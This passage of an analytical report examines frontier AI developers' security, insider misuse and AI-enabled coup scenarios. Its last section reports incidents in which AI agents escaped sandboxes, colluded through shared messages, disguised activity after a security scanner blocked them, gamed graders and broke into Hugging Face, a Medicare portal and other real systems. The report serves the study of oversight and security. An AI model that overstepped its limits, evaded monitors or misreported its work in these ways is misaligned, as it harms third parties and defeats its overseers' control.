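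If the leading company trains a stronger model, that model could be stolen or escape the company's control, which adds a risk that competitors' existing models do not pose. A company well behind the leaders can more plausibly claim that its next model changes little. So the company with the most to lose from a halt may also be the one whose training adds the most danger.

### Why competition is a poor excuse for weak security

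A developer can restrict access to its weights, isolate its training systems and repair known flaws without its rivals' agreement. Anthropic had no agreement with other companies when it took its own security and safety measures. Along with its delay, it moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

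If RAND is right about level 5, a developer can't reach it without government help. Strong security also slows down researchers, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't. A company might fall short of the highest standard for these reasons, but they don't show that it should keep training models that require that standard.

Competition makes security more important. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and says that companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Without an agreement, a developer has to defend against more potential thieves, including its rivals. Yet Anthropic no longer promises to meet the stronger standard when there is no agreement.

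Weak security also undermines the main reason for continuing to train. A careful developer says it must stay ahead so that less careful ones do not set the pace. If a less careful competitor can steal its newest model, each further advance may help that competitor.

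## Whether restricting release protects a model from theft

A release block keeps customers from using a model but leaves the weights on the developer's servers, where an intruder or a disloyal employee could copy them. How much the block protects against theft depends on what the thief wants.

### What a thief can take

Weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief also needs computers to run the model on and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The stolen copy runs without the developer's classifiers, account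 checks or monitoring.

A thief might instead want developers' methods for building and improving models, such as more efficient architectures, better ways of cleaning training data, and techniques for improving a model after pre-training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by RAND researchers of how to protect these methods, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

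Someone who steals a method still needs computing power, data and engineers to produce a working model, or a buyer who has them. But one method can improve many models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

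Methods are also much easier to take than weights, because a leading model's weights can take up terabytes, while a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. Experts at a workshop the researchers held in 2025 said a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They worried most about leaks through people, including employees who give away information by accident.

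The third possibility is to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many requests and training another model on the answers. This requires access to the model but no break-in. The copy may be worse than the original, and the copier needs a reasonably good model to start from. A related attack, model extraction, uses a model's answers to work out its weights or other internal details. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 mostly agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

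### What a release block stops

A release block stops outsiders from distilling a model through its public service, because they can't collect answers from a model they can't query. The block has to come early, though, since copiers keep the answers they have collected even if the developer withdraws the model after several months on the market.

Releasing a model only to selected partners still leaves some risk of theft. A partner, or someone who took over a partner's account, could distill the model. But the developer can watch a few accounts more closely than millions and close any that show suspicious activity. Such unauthorized access is serious, but it is easier to stop than a theft of weights because the model still runs on the developer's servers.

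A release block can also make the weights somewhat easier to protect. RAND lists five settings where they need protection: training, research, internal deployment, a public service, and another organization's own computers. A developer that doesn't release the model can avoid the last two. It can also isolate the model more, since a public service has to be online nearly all the time. This advantage shrinks if the company's staff and software use the model all day, because the model then needs connections to much of the company's network.

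Hiding a model's existence or capabilities may also make it slightly more secure. METR acknowledges this benefit, although it wants developers to disclose more about unreleased models. Keeping a model private also delays competitors who could copy ideas from the product without breaking in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce some ideas, such as training a model to reason before it answers.

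Restricting release does not stop an attacker who knows the model exists and can get into the company's systems. It removes the easiest way to copy the model's abilities, but the weights and most of the methods remain on those systems.

### Why stopping training does not undo the risk

Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the risks from their use of it, but someone can still steal the existing weights after training stops. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than internal use or public deployment.

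A training halt limits how capable a stolen model would be, but it doesn't make theft less likely. Thieves could still steal any checkpoint the developer keeps, and they could still learn its training methods from employees or from the company's code and documents.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much difference a halt could make. The numbers are invented and don't estimate any company's actual risk.

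Suppose a developer's current checkpoint would cause harm *H* if stolen, and the risk of theft is constant at 5% a year. The chance of at least one theft over six months is then 1 − exp(−0.05 × 0.5), or about 2.5%. If the developer continues training, it gets a checkpoint that would cause three times as much harm if stolen. For simplicity, assume it has this checkpoint for the whole six months.

| What the developer does | Harm if stolen | Chance of theft in six months | Expected harm |
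|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks release but continues training | 3*H* | 2.5% | 0.074*H* |
| Halts training and keeps the current checkpoint | *H* | 2.5% | 0.025*H* |
| Deletes every copy of the model at the start | None | 0% | 0 |

Continuing to train triples the expected harm compared with halting, which keeps it at the original level. Only deleting the model removes the expected harm from its theft, and deletion does nothing about other models. If the stronger checkpoint arrived halfway through the six months instead, the expected harm would be about 0.049*H*, roughly double that of halting.

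Better security could reduce the expected harm as much as the halt. If the developer continued training but cut the annual theft rate to a third of its original level, the expected harm would again be about 0.025*H*. Halting training and cutting the theft rate together would reduce it to about 0.008*H*.

The example probably understates the danger of continuing, because a more capable model may attract more capable thieves, and the theft rate would then rise along with the harm. But it may also overstate how much a halt helps, because a thief with enough resources can train a stolen model further. Anthropic allowed for this in version 2.2 of its policy by leaving a margin in its tests, in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it past a capability threshold.

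If the developer halts for six months and then resumes with the same security, it mostly postpones the larger risk. The delay could still be useful if society builds better defences in the meantime, or if similar models become public, so that a stolen one would add less risk. The stronger reason to halt is that it gives the developer time to improve security before it has a more dangerous model to protect. Anthropic's former promise to pause worked this way.

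Deletion is difficult because the developer has to find every copy, and RAND lists forgotten or less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers could get the weights. Deletion also doesn't remove a copy that a thief already has.

### RAND's five security levels

A company's annual risk of theft may be higher or lower than 5%, depending on its security and on who is trying to break in. RAND developed a scale of security levels after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines each level by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

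| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
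| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's first two security levels, SL1 and SL2, mostly require a company to apply ordinary security practices thoroughly. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the company has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and give them that access through software that makes copying difficult. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

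SL4 requires four such layers and relies on specialized hardware for the most important protections, because RAND assumes that state attackers know about undisclosed software flaws. SL5 requires eight layers and, except when a model is in production use, keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. It thought no company could use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Since then, IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out a first version of requirements for data centres.

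The levels are only a rough guide. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company's protection can also vary widely by type of attack. RAND identified 38 types, including software attacks, bribery and physical break-ins, and warned that strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

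Protecting training methods requires further measures, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale matched to the same attackers. Their main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people or systems have the whole of a valuable idea. At the two highest levels, this could require isolated buildings, intensive background checks and restrictions on researchers' travel. Protecting methods would probably disrupt ordinary research more than protecting weights, because it is harder to stop researchers from talking to one another than to secure a file.

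A company can therefore protect its weights well while leaving its methods exposed. The researchers give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 protection for its weights but only level 2 for its methods. Under the frameworks, whether training must halt depends mostly on whether the weights are secure, so a company could meet that security requirement while a competitor learned how to build a similar model.

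### What Google DeepMind recommends

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. It recommends security ranging from just above SL2 for misuse to SL4 for automated AI research, but outsiders can't determine from these recommendations which level it has reached. It adopts only RAND's goals for each level, not RAND's lists of specific measures.

Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the model from a well-defended company. This is reasonable if each attacker has to carry out the theft alone, but less convincing if a more skilled group steals the weights and then sells or publishes them.

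For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still considers stronger security probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and changes in society could reduce the damage after a theft. This reasoning depends on defenders having time to respond, and they would have little if the developer didn't notice the theft.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for AI research because a stolen model could help someone build still more powerful ones. It recommends only SL3 for a model that accelerates research without fully automating it, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from models integrated with a company's other systems, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. It recommends SL4 for full automation, although it says that a theft at this stage could be catastrophic. METR's template for developers requires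 essentially SL5 at a similar threshold. A developer that followed the template but could not yet reach SL5 would have to stop before building such a model.

### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic activated its own standard, ASL-3, in May 2025, and the standard remains part of its current policy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined the standard most fully. It required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with resources or backing comparable to a state's. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would not make the excluded attackers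 much more dangerous.

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to analyse likely routes of attack, control access to the weights, check the software and hardware it relied on, monitor for intruders, and arrange independent tests. It also had to show how a model would meet the standard when running on a partner's computers. It expected meeting the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees.

When Anthropic activated the standard, it described more than 100 security controls. For example, a second person has to approve access to the weights, and company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, a thief would need either a long time or an unusually large transfer, and either would give the company a chance to notice. The limits were preliminary, and Anthropic hoped to tighten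 them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult even for someone already deep inside its systems.

The experts RAND interviewed a year earlier disagreed about this kind of control. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic's experience is some evidence that a company can at least start using such limits on a working system, but it doesn't show that the limits would stop a capable thief. The limits also offer little protection for a training method that fits in a short message.

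#### Which insiders the standard excludes

The standard covers only what Anthropic calls "basic" insider risk, which comes from employees with no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuous access to those systems or can request temporary access.

This definition of sophistication depends on access, not skill. A talented hacker in the sales department would count as a basic insider if he had no access to the relevant systems, while an engineer whose job required access would count as sophisticated even with no particular talent for theft. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to take the weights.

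Before version 2.2, this exclusion was much narrower, and Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as minor, but whether it was depends on how many employees can access systems that process weights, and the policy doesn't give a number. The gap may be modest if only a small, closely watched group has access, but it is large if most of the technical staff does.

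The exclusion also affects protection against outsiders because, as RAND points out, measures against insiders help stop attackers who impersonate employees or take over their devices. Anthropic's standard is supposed to stop a criminal group but doesn't have to stop an engineer. If the group gains control of the engineer's account, the company's systems may not be able to tell them apart.

ASL-3 protects less against insiders than SL3, which should stop even a leading member of the research team. Anthropic may protect its models better than ASL-3 requires. Two-person approval makes theft harder for any single employee, and the company said in 2025 that it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic only had to meet the ASL-3 standard to continue training.

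Practice can also fall behind policy. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. RAND's SL2 would already prohibit this, because it requires companies to keep weights only on servers.

### What nobody knows about past thefts

Theft of a leading model is a real risk. RAND found that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cited reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

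Public reports can't show how many model thefts have happened, because the most capable attackers try to remain hidden. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Developers may also have commercial reasons to say little about the thefts they discover.

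Distillation is also hard to count, because requests sent to collect training data may look much like an ordinary customer's. If a competitor's model later behaves similarly, the cause could be copying, similar training data or independent work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much developers can achieve with better methods, since its models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power. They list distillation among the methods that helped, but they don't present the case as theft.

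AI may also be making theft easier. RAND assumes in its table that more serious attacks need more people, time and money. IFP warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, and by September 2026 OpenAI had rated one of its own models Critical for cyber capabilities. If a small group with such a model could carry out an operation that once took ten professionals, a company could become easier to steal from even if its security stayed the same.

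Defenders can find and repair flaws with the same models that attackers use, so either side might gain the advantage. But if a developer discovers an intrusion late, the thief will still have the weights even if the developer halts training or deletes its own copy.

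## Misuse by people inside the company

An employee who wants to misuse a model does not need to steal it, because he can already use it on the company's computers. He does not have to move large files, so limits on how fast data can leave the network would not stop him.

### Why internal access can be more dangerous than public access

Customers of a leading developer get a model that refuses many dangerous requests, and classifiers screen their prompts. Staff may have a version without either protection. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure on companies to weaken safeguards for internal use, because safeguards often make a model less capable. Companies also have less reason to worry about their reputation when no customers use the model.

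Employees may be able to change how a model behaves. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes each request. An employee who could write it freely could tell the model to always serve his own interests. Technical staff also regularly fine-tune models for research. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize power, warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. So even a company that never built a "helpful-only" model would have to control who fine-tunes its models and what they do with the results.

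Staff also have more computing power and wider permissions. A customer who wanted to run thousands of copies of a model would have to pay for them and might attract attention, while an employee could pass off the same job as an experiment. The model might also be able to write code for the systems that train later models. Stix and colleagues say the best current practice is for a human engineer to approve such code, but they think models may soon write it faster than people can review it.

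Outsiders can do little to catch problems with an internal model. Once a company releases a model, customers, researchers and journalists can find its faults, but they may not know that an unreleased model exists.

A malicious employee could do much more damage than a malicious customer, although employees as a group aren't necessarily a bigger threat than the public. There are far fewer employees, and the company knows who they are and can vet them.

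### A lone employee, a stolen account and the company's leaders

A lone employee might misuse the model directly or tamper with the training of its successor, but Stix and colleagues exclude this case from their report.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions and could run hidden jobs on the company's computers. Vetting staff doesn't help much, because the account's owner may be honest. The company has to notice when someone uses the account in a way that doesn't fit the owner's job.

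Leaders are the hardest insiders to control because they set the controls. Forethought, a research organization, thinks a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, for example by arguing that the access would make him more productive or reduce legal risk. Employees would find it hard to refuse.

| Control | Employee acting alone | Outsider with an employee's account | Senior leaders |
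|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Help unless his job requires access | Help unless the account has access | Leaders may exempt themselves |
| Logging and review | Can deter him or expose a pattern | Can expose unusual use of the account | Help only if the reviewers are independent |
| Approval by a second person | He needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague | The intruder needs a second account or has to deceive a colleague | A subordinate may approve under pressure |
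| Review before internal deployment | Can keep the riskiest versions from him | Can keep the riskiest versions off the account | Leaders may make the final decision |

### How exclusive access could become political power

Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next model. They begin using it for personal ends, either deliberately or by gradually drifting away from legitimate work. The model writes persuasive material, finds people's psychological weaknesses and plans complex schemes. In an ordinary company, such a plot would need more people and leave a paper trail. If the model is far ahead of anything the government has, the group might eventually hack automated weapons, secretly develop its own, or exploit military AI systems that obey illegal orders.

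The company would gain this lead over the government by using AI to automate AI research. Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that an advanced model raises this to nine times. At that rate, efficiency triples in six months, because the square root of nine is three, so the company makes a normal year's progress in half the time. It could do this largely through better software, without building the new data centres that would alert outsiders.

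The calculation assumes a model that only doubles the speed of progress, so after a year the company would be one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead would be valuable, but probably not enough to overpower a state. The scenario therefore also requires the acceleration to compound, with each model speeding up work on the next.

Forethought notes that a coup normally needs many people. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part, and even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only them, build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or keep for themselves the models that are best at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

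An AI company's chief executive could combine all three. He first replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow his orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and auditors miss it because their AI tools are weaker than the company's. The armed forces eventually buy systems that will obey him. He wouldn't need to control the whole military, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

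#### Assumptions and doubts

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and acknowledges that the models of April 2025 were far from this. The gap has since narrowed. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has said that it met its threshold for automated research, though partly because of what it expects from future models. Neither finding shows that a model could plan a coup or replace an army. Seizing power through secret loyalties also requires governments or armed forces to rely heavily on autonomous systems.

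Competition is another reason for doubt. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a rival's models could help expose a plot or defend against it. Forethought says its argument doesn't require a single dominant developer but accepts that the risk is much higher with one. Automated research might widen a small lead enough to produce such a developer, but this is a further assumption.

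The AI might also have goals of its own. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, one commenter argued that a coup leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but it would make a reckless leader's attempt even more dangerous.

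Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that they could still prevent most attempts to seize power, because many people would try only if an easy opportunity arose. It also points out that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. This is a good argument for building safeguards early, but those safeguards would offer little protection against a determined chief executive whose board always agrees with him.

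### How much evidence there is

There is little public evidence of insider misuse, and both reports rely on hypothetical scenarios rather than documented cases of staff causing severe harm with a frontier model. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their goals until they could act on them. The experiments show that a crude hidden loyalty is technically possible, but Forethought says that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put one into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

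Stix and colleagues give one loosely related example. In early 2025, the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spread misinformation. An xAI engineer apparently confirmed this. The case shows that someone inside a company can bias a widely used model with a single instruction, but it involved a public product and no catastrophic harm. Users also found the instruction, and they might not have been able to if the model had been internal.

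The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. Companies say little about internal use, and a company that discovered misuse might prefer to deal with it privately. Until recently, models were also less useful to an insider with catastrophic aims, so the lack of known misuse of earlier models is weak evidence about current ones.

### Which rules apply to employees

#### Anthropic

Anthropic addresses insiders most explicitly in its threshold for automated research. It recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers have to consider internal tools with weaker restrictions than their products, and the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission. Anthropic expects that they will need an internal usage policy and controls that stop anyone, "up to and including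 the company's CEO", from getting around it.

Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally. It does plan to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them. This AI would look for worrying behaviour by staff and models, and for training that conflicts with the published principles for how Anthropic's models should behave. The search might expose an attempt to add a secret loyalty to a model, if the person responsible can't alter the logs or the AI that reads them.

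At its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic considers misuse only by people who use its products or steal the weights. This leaves out an employee who gets weapons advice from an internal tool. A developer could satisfy the wording of the recommendation with strong product safeguards and good security, yet leave this employee free to misuse the model. The older ASL-3 standard was better in this respect because it also covered use by staff.

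Anthropic has some checks on its leaders. It gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Reports, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy and promises to protect the people who complain. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

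#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The safeguards that OpenAI requires while it develops a Critical model should cover misuse by staff, although the company doesn't say so. At the High threshold, the rules for internal use are mainly about misaligned models, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives the same interpretation. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks covered. It did not name insider misuse, though "security risk management" could cover some of it.

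OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach may indirectly reduce misuse by employees. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company was tightening permissions and network access across its research systems. It was responding to what its models had done, but a model with fewer permissions is also less useful to a dishonest employee. The new monitoring covers RL training and evaluations that involve tools, so it would not necessarily catch an employee's everyday requests.

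Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses of a model only when the model reaches either its AI research threshold or its stealth threshold. A model that was good only at designing weapons would not trigger this review, so the company would rely on its baseline controls on staff.

#### What the frameworks leave out

Forethought proposes controls that would be harder for one person to defeat. A company could require several people to approve access to a helpful-only model, and make staff use it through a service that logs every request. Reviewers would compare the logs with each person's duties, since a single request may look harmless on its own. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would check all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering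 but not a loyalty somebody added during training.

Stix and colleagues suggest two internal bodies, one to manage the deployment of models inside the company and another to oversee the first body's decisions. They also want the company to write a safety document for each model before staff use it, and to share the document with selected employees and government agencies.

#### Reporting duties

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, but their main safety report on a model is due when they place it on the market. A model that a company uses only internally might therefore never need that report.

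### What a release block or a training halt would change

A release block does not stop employees from misusing a model, and it may lengthen the time when only the company has access. Forethought warns that a delay of a few months could create an enormous gap in capabilities once AI research speeds up. At the growth rates Stix and colleagues assume, a company that held back a model for six months would end that period with algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as the model's at the normal pace of progress, and three times as efficient at the faster pace.

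To limit insider misuse, Forethought recommends sharing dangerous models with several trusted groups, such as auditors, government AI institutes and people from different branches of government, and having more than one party monitor how the models are used. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies was a step in this direction, although such customers probably don't get the unrestricted versions that staff may have. Publishing a dangerous model would be a poor remedy because it would give criminals the same capabilities.

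A company that restricts access to a handful of people reduces the danger from rogue employees and stolen accounts, but increases the danger from the people who still have access. For its most capable models, it therefore needs to give access to a group small enough to vet and monitor, but with enough independent members that no leader can use a model in secret.

During a training halt, the company can't build a more powerful model for insiders to misuse, and nobody can use an official training run to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. But staff can still use the current model for anything it can already do, and they might have more computing power for it if the company reassigns its training chips.

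Limits on internal use address this misuse directly. Barring staff from using the model for practical work would protect against misuse by most of them, but testers and safety researchers would still need access, so the company would have to log and review what they did. It could instead let staff use a restricted version for ordinary work and require a second person's approval for anything more. To apply these limits to the chief executive as well, the company would have to give control of the approvals and a copy of the logs to someone the chief executive can't overrule or dismiss.

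## Unauthorized actions by models during training and internal use

A model can damage other people's systems before its release even if nobody inside the company intends harm. During training and testing, developers now let a model with tools work on one task for hours or days. If the model goes beyond that task, a gap in its isolation can let it reach real computers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computers in this way several times between April and July 2026.

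### How a score can reward actions nobody asked for

In an RL run, the grader may score only the model's result, not how the model got it. If a missing file or broken tool makes a task impossible to complete by permitted means, a model that stops and reports the fault gets no reward, while one that finds the answer by an unauthorized route may get full reward. Training then makes the model more likely to try such routes again. Researchers call this reward hacking.

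After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its old training records for examples of unauthorized actions. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to set a particular time on a post on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to do this, so the agent took administrator rights over its machine and changed the record. Both agents earned a positive score.

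This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it has too many tasks to be sure that a model can solve each one as intended. It also can't penalize every unexpected method, because developers often want an agent to find clever shortcuts.

Persistence makes the problem of unauthorized actions worse. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped at a barrier and returned to the user, while newer ones keep trying. The longer OpenAI let its agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings.

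### A research result on a public website

On 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed problems with an unreleased model built for very long tasks and available to some of its staff. During an internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its result on GitHub.

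OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. The damage was slight, and the conflicting instructions partly explain the model's behaviour. In another incident, which is harder to excuse, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted, and when a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing. It stated this aim in its written reasoning.

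OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. It then restored limited access. OpenAI argues that its tests had missed the behaviour and that limited, monitored use exposed it.

This is a fair argument against banning internal use altogether. But OpenAI found the problem by letting it happen, which is tolerable only if the model can't reach anything valuable. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's account of what the model did, apart from the GitHub submission.

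### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. A statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the restriction and opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

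Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the breach's impact "relatively minor". The delay in reporting the breach was more serious. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of its models' misconduct, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It sent the notice by email to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government had not detected the breach itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

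TechRadar describes the task as part of an internal capability evaluation, while Cyprus Mail and Information Age describe it only as research. The difference matters because a ban on practical internal use would cover ordinary research but might not cover an evaluation.

### How some 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face was much more serious, and the behaviour behind it first appeared in training. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and looked for it using someone else's Hugging Face credentials, which had leaked online. By 26 May, agents that were supposed to have no internet access had found a way to get it, and agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared software service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around that time.

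In late June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access early the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

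The evaluation, called ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, which suggests that agents mostly messaged one another when they couldn't solve a task honestly.

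Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's public service. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence linking the intrusion to its own agents.

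The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI instead explains the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks.

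Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). That may be true, but it doesn't mean the agents misunderstood their instructions.

The outside investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had investigated the attack, so most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

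### Three organizations and an open internet connection

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organizations, and the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

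In each run, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided it.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

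- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, which held several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and it continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
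- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information about their environment. That information explains why the attacks began, but it is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour, since that model continued after it had better information. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 did not behave ideally either. It is cautiously encouraged that its newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

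### Which restriction would have prevented each incident

The table assumes that the developer already had the model. Halting training early enough would have kept any of these models from existing, but neither company's framework appears to have required it.

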